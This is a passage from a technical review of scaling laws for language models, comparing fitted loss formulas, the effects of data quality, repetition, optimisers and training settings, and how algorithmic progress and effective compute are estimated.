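D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β))

The two laws recommend different ratios of tokens to parameters because their fitted α and β differ. On the Farseer grid, the additive law gives an exponent of +0.03 for how this ratio changes with compute, so the ratio is almost constant, while the Skaling law gives −0.11. Videau and colleagues also estimated the exponent directly from the slopes of the measured surface, without assuming either formula, and got −0.14 and −0.15 with two methods. Extrapolated to 2×10^25 operations, almost 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the grid, the additive law recommends about 380 tokens per parameter, and the other estimates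 give 20 to 40. The paper mentions a 100-fold discrepancy at frontier compute, but this extrapolation gives a little over tenfold.

The direction of the trend isn't settled. Li and colleagues, working from the same family of runs, concluded that the best ratio rises steadily with compute. They note that this matches how developers trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but that is weak support, since developers also have an incentive to use more data because the trained model is then cheaper to run. The Skaling law gives a slightly rising ratio on the Meta grid, and the same equation with the OpenEuroLLM constants gives an exponent of about +0.17. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the dataset and architecture.

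Choosing the wrong ratio does less harm than these numbers suggest. With the Skaling constants for the Farseer grid, training at 380 tokens per parameter instead of the predicted optimum of about 34 raises the loss by roughly 3%. Making up the difference would take about 1.6 times the compute, a delay of about four months if compute grows fourfold a year.

Measurements on code show the same flatness. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the same large amount of compute for training runs at 20, 150 and 424 tokens per parameter, and got losses of 0.2568, 0.2538 and 0.2585. The Farseer law had predicted the optimum at 150, and the additive law had predicted it close to there, but the highest loss was less than 2% above the lowest.

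### Do more flexible laws extrapolate better?

The Skaling law has six fitted numbers and the Farseer law has nine. In the Farseer law, both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term change with model size, so that each size has its own learning curve:

L = U(N) + B(N)/D^(A(N))

U, B and A are each the exponential of a constant plus a power of N, and each has three fitted numbers. Li and colleagues fitted this law to small models and predicted six runs outside the fitted grid, including one with 25.1 billion parameters. The law's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive law, and its error on the 25.1-billion-parameter model was 0.47%.

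Videau and colleagues could not reproduce an advantage of that size. In their tests on the same grid, the Farseer law's far error was 2.43%, almost the same as the additive law's, and it varied by nearly 2 points between repeated fits. The Farseer law was also worse than the additive law inside the grid. A law that flexible should do better on points so close to the data it was fitted to, so the computer search probably failed to find good constants. The original fitting method works in stages on differences between neighbouring runs, which requires a complete grid. The Meta team tried that method too, but it gave no significant improvement except on the runs with more data. Li and colleagues may still be right about what the law can do on a full grid. But forecasters usually have neither a complete set of runs nor that fitting procedure, so a law that only works with both is less useful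 to them.

The comparison also depends on how well researchers fit the additive law. On 117 code models, Luo and colleagues found an average error of 0.82% for the Farseer law and 1.03% for the additive one. On the three large runs described above, the Farseer law's errors were between 0.1% and 1.0% and the additive law's between 1.7% and 3.5%. When Videau and colleagues refitted the code grid, the additive law's error inside the grid was only 0.28%. They had held out the largest runs before fitting, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the 1.03%, but some of the Farseer law's lead on code may come from a weak additive fit. The two laws also differ in the limit, where the additive fit to the code runs has a floor of 0.22 and the Farseer fit has none.

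In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose a much more flexible formula that covers many inputs at once, including model size, dataset size, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. On logarithmic axes, it consists of flat surfaces joined by smooth bends. One component contains the product of the inputs, which allows them to interact, and others describe what happens when a single input limits performance. They argue for including more inputs because knowing more about a run can never make its result less predictable. This holds only with unlimited runs to learn from, because fitting the formula to a limited number of runs introduces the estimation error that Shmueli describes.

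The formula extrapolated best on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks. On the original Chinchilla runs, its typical error was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the additive law.

Caballero and colleagues also built three simplified versions of their formula for comparison. With enough bends, each can approximate any smooth surface, as the full formula can, but they lack some of its structure, such as separate limits for each input. They usually extrapolated worse, so the ability to fit any smooth surface evidently doesn't help a formula predict where it has no data. In one test, predicting common-sense reasoning scores for a recurrent network (an alternative to the transformer), the most generic version had about five times the error of the additive law, which has only five fitted numbers.

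The Farseer, Skaling and OpenEuroLLM studies all found that the additive law errs systematically when size and data vary widely, and all reduced the error by letting the two interact. The six-parameter Skaling law beat the nine-parameter Farseer law on most of the held-out tests, so flexibility alone does not explain the improvement. It seems to matter more that the formula curves in the right direction where there are no runs. Nobody has yet compared the Skaling law with the formula from Caballero and colleagues on the same held-out runs, so there is no overall ranking.

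Even the most flexible of these laws can predict a change only if the fitted runs show some sign of it. Caballero and colleagues studied a small network that makes no visible progress on a puzzle for the first few hundred training steps and then improves. Their formula could predict the improvement, but only if some of the fitted runs lay close enough to the bend in the curve. Even in a noiseless simulation with the correct formula, it was impossible to extrapolate past a bend too far beyond the fitted runs.

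## What happens to the fit when data quality changes or data runs short?

Every formula so far measures training data by counting tokens, so a million tokens of spam count the same as a million tokens from a textbook, and a page the model has already read ten times counts the same as a new one. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model three times, each time on 30 billion tokens of web text. The model averaged 31.5% on four benchmarks when the text was a random sample, 35.6% when it came from the 20% of pages that a quality classifier rated highest, and 36.5% when it came from the top 5%. Model size, token count and compute were the same each time, so a formula with only those inputs makes the same prediction for all three.

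Developers improve training text by filtering out advertising and garbled pages, removing exact or near copies, and adjusting the mixture of sources, such as the share of code or scientific papers. They also use language models to rewrite web pages as clean articles, textbook chapters or questions and answers, which is one kind of synthetic data.

### How cleaning the text moves the fitted numbers

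Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of one web crawl, 14 by filtering it and 9 using text rewritten by a language model. They trained more than 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the additive law separately for each version. They tested every model on the same outside texts, such as Wikipedia and legal opinions, because testing each model on its own kind of text would favour whichever dataset was easiest to predict.

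The table covers one sequence of filters, each applied on top of the last. A and α are in the model-size term, B and β are in the data term, and E is the floor.

| Training text | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting web text | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Garbled and placeholder text removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
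| Exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Every fitted value changed, with the data coefficient and data exponent falling at each step and the size exponent rising sharply before dropping back. Rewriting the web text as questions and answers raised the size exponent from 0.38 to 0.47 and lowered the data exponent from 0.32 to 0.29. Simple statistics of the text do not predict these shifts, since some datasets with nearly identical word-frequency distributions had clearly different exponents.

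Across the filtered datasets, the coefficient and exponent of each term rose and fell together, with rank correlations of 0.88 for model size and 0.96 for data. This is partly arithmetic. The runs have around a billion parameters, and a billion to the power 0.05 is about 2.8, so raising the exponent by 0.05 requires a coefficient about 2.8 times as large to predict the same loss for those runs. A higher exponent alone therefore doesn't mean the data is better.

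The data exponent and coefficient need to be read together. Removing exact duplicates lowered the exponent from 0.171 to 0.156, which looks worse by itself, but it also cut the coefficient by almost two-thirds. The data term was half as large as before at 10 billion tokens and would be 56% as large at 15.6 trillion, the amount used for Llama 3.1. The lower exponent would not cancel the benefit until about 10^30 tokens.

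Ardalani and colleagues also report that, by their fitted curves, removing exact duplicates discarded 17% of the text and cut the compute needed to reach the same loss about a hundredfold. With a compute exponent of 0.11, though, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 40%.

The curves for different datasets often cross, so the best dataset in small runs may not be the best in large ones. The recommended balance between model size and data also depends on the dataset. At Llama 3.1's compute, the best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182, although the loss changes fairly little near the optimum.

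The floors in the table are not reliable. Ardalani and colleagues fitted the additive law to 299 pairs of training and test text, and in 59% of them the fitted floor was near zero, which is impossible if text is partly unpredictable. This happened in 82% of the pairs with fewer than 30 runs and 26% of those with more than 45. When they pulled the floor toward a theoretical estimate, only 3.3% of the floors stayed near zero, and the other fitted numbers still differed consistently between datasets.

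So cleaning probably does change the exponents, but poor tuning is another possible cause. All the models used the same peak learning rate, whatever their size or dataset. If one dataset needed a different rate for its larger models, poor tuning would show up as a change in the size exponent.

Measured data quality also depends on the test text. Rankings of the filters by any one fitted number agreed only partly across test texts, with average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.46. Rankings of the rewritten datasets were much more stable.

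### A law with terms for quality and repetition

Liu and colleagues tried to include data quality in the formula. They scored the documents in a web corpus, sorted them into six bands, and built training sets with a chosen share from each band. In the most selective mixture, 80% of the tokens came from the best 5% of documents. The training set had as many tokens as the source corpus, so the model trained on that band 16 times on average.

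They replaced compute with a quantity they call information:

I = Σ f·M·log K·(1 − e^(−λR/log K))

The sum runs over the quality bands. M is the number of different tokens from a band, R is the average number of times the model trains on them, and f is the information per token. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ measures how quickly the model learns from text and increases with model size. Loss then follows the power law L = 3.74·I^(−0.044).

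In the fit, a token from one band is worth about 40% as much as a token from the band above, so a token from the fifth band is worth about 2.5% as much as one from the top band. The last factor describes repetition. If λ/log K were 0.1, for example, a model would extract 63% of a text's information in ten readings and 80% in sixteen, so 60% more reading would give only 26% more information.

When little text repeats, the last factor is close to λR/log K. The two logarithms cancel, and I becomes λ times a token count weighted by quality. For a fixed mixture, quality is then a constant factor that changes only the coefficient, but this no longer holds when much of the text repeats.

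Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs, covering nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and three mixtures. They then predicted the results of new mixtures and of models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. Because loss changes slowly with information, a 0.96% error in loss corresponds to misjudging the information by about 24%, which is still good.

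Choosing between mixtures is a harder test of the law. On 25 random mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, so the law accounted for a little over half of the variation in loss.

An ordinary power law in compute, fitted to models in the same size range, matched those models well but predicted too low a loss for the larger ones, and the gap grew with compute. This may be because each mixture kept the same number of readings at every scale, while under the information formula larger models learn more from the first few readings and gain less from later ones.

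The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Liu and colleagues' appendix shows similar deviations in training sets with almost no repetition, so something else contributes. Leaving the loss floor out of the fit could bend the curve in the same way. Their "loss" also comes from answers to five benchmarks, so the finding may not carry over exactly to next-token prediction.

Even the improved law doesn't account for how far a run's token count exceeds the optimum for its compute. The main runs used about 1.9 times the optimum. When Liu and colleagues trained on five times the optimum, the results fell on a separate, nearly parallel line, a shift they have no theoretical explanation for.

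The law also implies that the best mixture changes with scale. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens from a 500-billion-token source, the predicted best mixture takes 76% from the top band. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens from the same source, it takes about 40% from the top band, 39% from the second and 21% from the third. A developer who follows the law would change the mixture with scale, so a fit to runs with one fixed mixture would not describe the developer's runs.

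### When developers run out of new text

Training on the same text more than once matters more as new text becomes scarce. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that language models' training sets would be as large as the whole stock of public human-written text in 2026. A developer who has run out of new text can still add compute, but only by training a larger model or making more passes (epochs) over the same text.

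Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the additive law to repeated data in 2023 by replacing data and model size with effective quantities that depend on the number of epochs. Baron and colleagues point out that extra epochs always help under this law, but too many make real models overfit, meaning they memorise the training text and do worse on new text.

Bryant and Liu separate unique tokens, D, from the total number of tokens the model reads, T:

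L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. The three terms in h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, which increases with parameter count and decreases with more unique text. When h is small, the formula is close to an additive law with an extra overfitting term. When h is large, the loss levels off at L₀ instead of growing without limit.

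In ordinary pretraining the model reads each token once, so the number of tokens processed, T, equals the number of unique tokens, D. The data term in the Chinchilla law therefore combines the benefit of more training with the benefit of more varied text. Once new text runs out, T can keep growing but D can't, and a fit to single-epoch runs gives little guidance on how much of the past improvement will continue.

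Bryant and Liu refitted their law to five published sets of language-model runs, again holding out the runs that used the most compute. Only one set, from Muennighoff and colleagues, includes repeated text. On that set, the typical error was 9.3% for the additive law, 8.3% for Muennighoff and colleagues' own law and 6.0% for Bryant and Liu's. The error of Bryant and Liu's law was 0.8% on the original Chinchilla runs, which have no repetition, so runs with repeated text are evidently much harder to predict.

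Another recent law, from Lovelace and colleagues (2026), adds a penalty for overfitting that grows with the number of epochs and with model size. Baron and colleagues found that the fitted law makes a strange forecast. For a dataset of 100 million tokens, it predicts that loss falls until about 10^18 operations and then rises with more compute, even with the best choice of model size and epochs.

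Part of the cause was that Lovelace and colleagues used the same weight decay for all the runs in each sweep. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, which limits memorisation. Baron and colleagues tuned weight decay and learning rate for 110 combinations of data, model size and epochs. The best weight decay rose in proportion to the number of epochs to the power 0.66, so a run with 16 times as many epochs needs about six times as much weight decay.

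With better settings alone, the loss still rose eventually, but at a higher compute budget. Baron and colleagues removed the rise by also using some of the compute to train several models separately and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. On 100 million tokens, the older approach reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations. The new one reached 3.27 at the same budget and less than 3.20 at 10^20.

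The overfitting penalty in the older law thus also combined two things, a real limit from the shortage of text and the effect of a setting that should have changed with scale. A forecaster who took the penalty as the limit on what a model can learn from 100 million tokens would have been too pessimistic. Nobody knows how far this carries over to frontier models, because these experiments used at most 400 million unique tokens, and Llama 3.1 was trained on about 39,000 times as many.

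### Is algorithmic progress mostly better data?

Measures of "algorithmic progress", a term Epoch AI calls "a bit of a misnomer", count better data along with better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, for example, measures how much less compute models need over time to reach a given score on two fixed test sets, so cleaner training text counts as progress.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data accounts for a large share of the gains credited to better algorithms. Its main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. It attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the maths, code and knowledge questions in common benchmarks. Gains from data are easy to mistake for the effect of scale, because nobody has released a model as large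 as GPT-4 trained on data like GPT-3's.

The essay says it offers no detailed evidence, but proposes testing every combination of old and new training recipes and datasets at the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The experiment combined seven public model recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo 2 (2025), with seven public datasets from the same years, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

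The post concludes that recipe gains and data gains are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute savings did not multiply. The separate factors of 12.0 and 3.7 would give about 44 together, while the measured joint improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. A forecaster who multiplied the separately measured factors would overstate past progress about threefold.

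The most serious objection is that efficiency gains can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that improvements that help equally at every scale reduce compute by less than a factor of ten in total. When the results are extrapolated to the 2025 frontier, which the paper puts at 2×10^23 operations, these improvements account for less than 10% of the gain. MIT FutureTech's summary of the same research, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the last decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to methods that help more as compute grows.

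The data experiment stopped at 10^19 operations, a factor of 20,000 below that frontier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old and a new architecture perform equally well at 10^19 operations, but reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.10 for the old one and 0.12 for the new one. An experiment at that scale would show no gain from the new architecture, but the old one would need about seven times as much compute to match the new one at 2×10^23 operations.

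This objection does not settle the matter either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took its figures for data improvements from the literature rather than measuring them in its own runs. Ardalani and colleagues found that data gains also vary with scale. The post suggests that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. The post's benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English, also favor some datasets over others. The Pile, a broad collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than an older and much smaller set of web pages.

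In small pretraining runs, better public datasets have saved about three times as much compute as better public recipes. The ratio for frontier models is unknown, and the experiment did not cover synthetic data or later training stages such as reinforcement learning.

### If quality stops improving

The experiment gives a rough idea of the risk of extending past trends. Recipes and data together improved compute efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, and recipes alone by a factor of 1.24. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute would grow about 6.3 times a year while data keeps improving and about 5.0 times a year if it stops. If data stopped improving, a forecaster who had assumed it would continue would overstate effective compute by a factor of about 3.3 after five years. Published estimates of total algorithmic progress are higher, around threefold a year, so the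 error could be larger.

There is some reason to expect a slowdown. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and stricter selection leaves less text. Ardalani and colleagues' full sequence of filters kept only about 1% of its input. A developer who filters harder while training longer has to repeat more data, so a forecast can't simply extend the trends in both quality and unique tokens. Liu and colleagues' formula describes this trade-off, though only for one kind of corpus and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

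New sources of text could keep the trend going, such as questions and worked answers that developers pay experts to write, and synthetic text. Ardalani and colleagues found that mixing rewritten and natural text worked better than using either alone, and that the best ratio depended on scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past dataset improvements are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error, so progress on data could speed up.

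## What do architecture, optimiser and training settings do to the fitted numbers?

Training settings once led much of the field to the wrong balance between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues later put the exponent near 0.5. With a hundred times the compute, a developer using 0.73 would make the model 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text, while one using 0.5 would increase both tenfold. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, report that the older advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

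### Why the two laws disagreed

Porian and colleagues reproduced the older result and then corrected one thing at a time. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two web datasets. At each compute budget they found the size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to those sizes. The table gives the exponent after each change. Each row keeps the changes above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate.

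| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw data gave 0.88, which they corrected to 0.73 to account for their very large batches.

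The way size and compute are counted makes the largest single difference to the fitted numbers. A language model's output layer turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they calculated compute, which understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model size really grows 3.2-fold when compute grows tenfold, an exponent of 0.5. If the omission halves the apparent size and compute of the smaller model and hardly affects the larger one, size seems to grow 6.3-fold and compute 20-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.61.

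Warm-up is an opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, the best amount of text was close to or below that, so small models had to train on more text than they needed to finish the warm-up. Beyond that point, the best amount of text grew slowly, and most of the extra compute seemed to belong in bigger models. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

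Kaplan and colleagues also used about 524,000 tokens per update, so a small model at its best budget got only a few hundred updates. Tuning the batch size and learning rate for each model size removed the rest of the gap. Decaying the learning rate separately for each budget lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reached an exponent of 0.5 without any decay, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the schedule caused the gap.

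In the reproduction on RefinedWeb, the best number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 across compute budgets before these corrections, and from 14 to 16 after all of them.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion while training almost no models. They started from the fitted Chinchilla law, removed the embedding parameters from its counts of size and compute, and simulated training runs over Kaplan's range of model sizes. A power law fitted to the simulated runs had an exponent of 0.74 with the published Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with a corrected set from Epoch AI. The simulated relationship was not a true power law, but a power law fitted it well enough over that range. Embeddings make up half of a model with about 20 million total parameters but a negligible share of large models, so the bias disappears with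 scale.

They then trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embeddings gave 0.74. The same adjustments, along with Kaplan's choice of a formula without a loss floor, also explain most of the difference between Kaplan's exponent for loss against compute (0.057) and Chinchilla's (0.155 to 0.178). The simulated runs gave 0.066 to 0.069.

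Pearce and Song call the counting error the main cause, while Porian and colleagues also consider warm-up and tuning important. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they changed each factor in real runs at roughly Kaplan's scale, using about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiments. Pearce and Song also started from the corrected 0.73, which left less for batch size to explain.

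A good fit to the loss would not have revealed the errors in the Kaplan-style set-up. When Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each compute budget, its curve almost coincided with the curve from the fully corrected set-up. Poor settings had raised the loss of small runs, while leaving the output layer out of the compute count had understated their compute, and the two effects roughly cancelled. The two set-ups still implied very different model sizes for the same compute budget.

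### Different optimisers, nearly interchangeable fits

Fitting a separate law to each recipe often produces numbers too unstable to compare. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted the additive law separately to each of five optimisers: AdamW, the standard choice, and the newer Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP. They did more than 250 runs, with models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

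The size exponent was 0.49 for AdamW and 0.34 for Scion, so the two optimisers appear to benefit very differently from larger models. The table shows what the fitted constants give for a model with 300 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, which is within the range of the experiments. The figures are approximate because the published constants are rounded.

| Optimiser | Size exponent | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
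|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 2.11 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 2.57 |
| Muon | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 2.53 |
| Scion | 0.34 | 1.80 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 2.57 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 2.59 |
| SOAP | 0.44 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.55 |

The fits' predicted losses differ by about 2%, but their size terms differ by a factor of 1.7. Fits with a lower floor have larger size and data terms, so they divide nearly the same loss differently among the three terms.

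Volkova and colleagues tested the stability of the constants by leaving out one run at a time and refitting. AdamW's size coefficient, A, was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. The exponent α changed with A, so A/N^α stayed nearly constant. The same compensation appears in Ardalani and colleagues' fits to different datasets.

The choice of runs can make a fitted law less reliable. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), fits to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters predicted loss poorly at other ratios. On average, the additive law explained 78% of the variation in loss at those ratios, and Kaplan's formula explained 50%. In 183 of the paper's 900 fits of Kaplan's formula, the search adjusted only the exponents and left both scale constants almost exactly at a starting guess, so those constants reflect the guess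 rather than the data.

Volkova and colleagues propose a law in which all the optimisers share exponents:

L = A/(ρN·N)^α + B/(ρD·D)^β + E

The five ordinary constants come from a fit to the AdamW runs, and each other optimiser then adds only two fitted numbers, ρN and ρD. Relative to AdamW, ρN measures how much larger the model effectively becomes, and ρD measures how much more data it effectively has. A ρD of 2 means that training on a billion tokens with that optimiser has the same effect as training on two billion with AdamW.

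To compare the approaches, the team fitted both to models below one billion parameters and predicted the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. For every optimiser, the shared law's squared prediction error was less than half that of the separate fits, even though its error on the runs used for fitting was at least three times theirs. This is another example of Shmueli's trade-off between bias and variance.

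In both model families ρN stayed close to 1, so the newer optimisers mainly made better use of data. The size of the gain depended on the rest of the training setup. Muon's ρD was 2.08 on OLMo 2-style models and 1.41 on Llama-style models, which also used a different dataset. When the team measured compute as running time, Muon's gain nearly vanished. Its ρC, the equivalent multiplier for time, was 1.01, compared with 1.44 for SOAP.

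The shared law assumes the same exponents for every optimiser, so fitting it can't show whether an optimiser changes one. Volkova and colleagues' own theory gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because in the simplified quadratic problem they analyse, switching from ordinary gradient descent to an accelerated version raises the exponent by one. They reconcile this with a shared exponent by assuming a suitable transformation between the theoretical loss and the measured one. They also mention earlier work in which the data savings from newer optimisers shrank as models grew. A constant ρD is a good summary over the sizes they tested, but there is less reason to trust it at frontier scale.

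### Curves that line up

Training can become very regular when researchers adjust the settings properly for each model size. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared whole training curves instead of final losses. It divided each model's loss by its final loss and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves then roughly coincided, or "collapsed", for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, whose training compute differed by a factor of about 1,000.

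It requires three things to be the same for every model: the shape of the learning rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and a quantity called the AdamW timescale,

τ = B/(ηλD)

Here B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the number of training tokens. The timescale τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates. Changes to the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had the same effect on the curve if they changed τ by the same amount. The curves for the Llama 2 models, which differ in both tokens per parameter and τ, do not collapse onto a single curve.

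Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras then trained a family of models called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. The curves lined up closely at 80. At 20 they deviated slightly early in training, which the team attributes to warm-ups that took up different fractions of the runs, a milder form of the problem in Kaplan's experiments. At 234 the larger models departed from the curve late in training, when their loss improved more on the training text than on held-out text.

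This supports fits to runs from a well-controlled recipe, since it shows that hyperparameters need not affect the exponent. Porian and colleagues found something similar for final loss. A power law with a floor extrapolated well from their tuned runs but poorly from their other set-ups. A 901-million-parameter model trained on a larger budget matched the predicted trend.

However, Bergsma and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call collapse a signature of compute-efficient training. They say matching settings are enough to produce it, so a family of models that all used the same poor τ should collapse too. Dividing each curve by its final loss also removes the quantity a forecaster wants to predict, so the curves could collapse whatever trend their final losses follow.

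Published rules also differ on how to adjust training settings as runs grow. Ajroldi and colleagues compared three rules for the best learning rate. With the amount of data fixed, the rate is proportional to model size to the power −0.36 in Porian and colleagues' rule, −0.42 in Ajroldi and colleagues' own and −0.71 in a companion study to Li and colleagues' work. The rules mostly agree if model and data grow together. When both increase tenfold, all three cut the learning rate to between 39% and 47% of its old value. Formulas for loss can likewise agree when model and data grow together but differ otherwise.

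Ajroldi and colleagues also found that decaying the learning rate at the end of training helps larger models more, and generally helps more in longer runs. A law fitted without decay would omit this benefit and probably underestimate the exponent. Skipping decay is still tempting, because the decay runs took nearly 80% of the study's compute.

### Does a better method multiply compute or change the exponent?

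The same distinction matters for algorithmic progress. If a new method has reducible loss A₂/C^α₂ and the old one has A₁/C^α₁, a run of the new method with compute C matches a run of the old method with compute

C_old = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) · C^(α₂/α₁)

When the exponents are equal, this is C multiplied by a constant. When the new exponent is larger, the multiplier grows with compute.

A team at MIT designed the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to tell these cases apart. They trained three kinds of network on the same web text: a modern transformer, an older transformer without four improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced. The models had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each kind. With an assumed floor of 1.9, the fitted compute exponents were 0.093 for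 the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two transformers are close enough to treat the improvements between them as a constant multiplier. Even if the gap of 0.004 is real, it would multiply the gain by only about 1.6 over a 100,000-fold increase in compute. The gap between transformers and LSTMs is much larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the fits to 2017 levels of compute gives a factor of about 77.

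As in the experiment on recipes and datasets, separately measured gains did not multiply when combined. The product of the individual improvements, including the switch from LSTMs, was a 21.7-fold gain, but using all of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain.

The team then extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times since the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of compute 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The team therefore counted the correction of Kaplan's advice on model size as algorithmic progress. The value of that correction also depends on scale, because under the Chinchilla law the two recommendations perform about equally well in part of the range Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverge as compute grows.

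The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest runs used roughly 2×10^17 operations, so the result extrapolates by a factor of about 60,000. Widening or narrowing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but that error mainly measures how closely the points fit a line.

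Tuning is a more serious source of error. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. The LSTM runs all used the same batch size, for example, and the MIT team acknowledges that better settings could change the LSTM's exponent. Porian and colleagues' work on Kaplan's law shows how much poor settings in small models can distort a trend. However, the MIT team also found that transformers trained with SGD, an older optimiser, had almost the same exponent as those trained with AdamW, which suggests that many changes do act as plain multipliers.

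*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, all after the switch to transformers. By comparison, the MIT team estimated a factor of less than 100 for all progress since 2012 at low compute. The figures are not directly comparable, because training time can also fall when software makes better use of a chip, and the MIT team tested only some innovations. Still, a 700-fold gain at a fixed, modest loss is hard to reconcile with the view that nearly all progress depends on larger runs.

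The multipliers treated as constant may depend on scale. The MIT team assigned a fixed factor of two to mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of their parameters for each token. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the AI research organisation Forethought in August 2026, cites estimates from two studies of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and a twentyfold gain at 10^20. Each study found that the gain grew with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely, as would be expected if it is sensitive to the rest of the training recipe.

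### When effective compute is not one quantity

Effective compute is a valid single quantity only if g, the multiplier for better methods, does not depend on compute. With the LSTM and transformer exponents above, a transformer run of C operations matches an LSTM run whose compute is proportional to C^1.39. Quadrupling physical compute then multiplies the LSTM-equivalent compute by about 6.9, even if nobody improves the transformer. Someone who assumed a constant g would attribute the extra factor of 1.7 to new algorithms.

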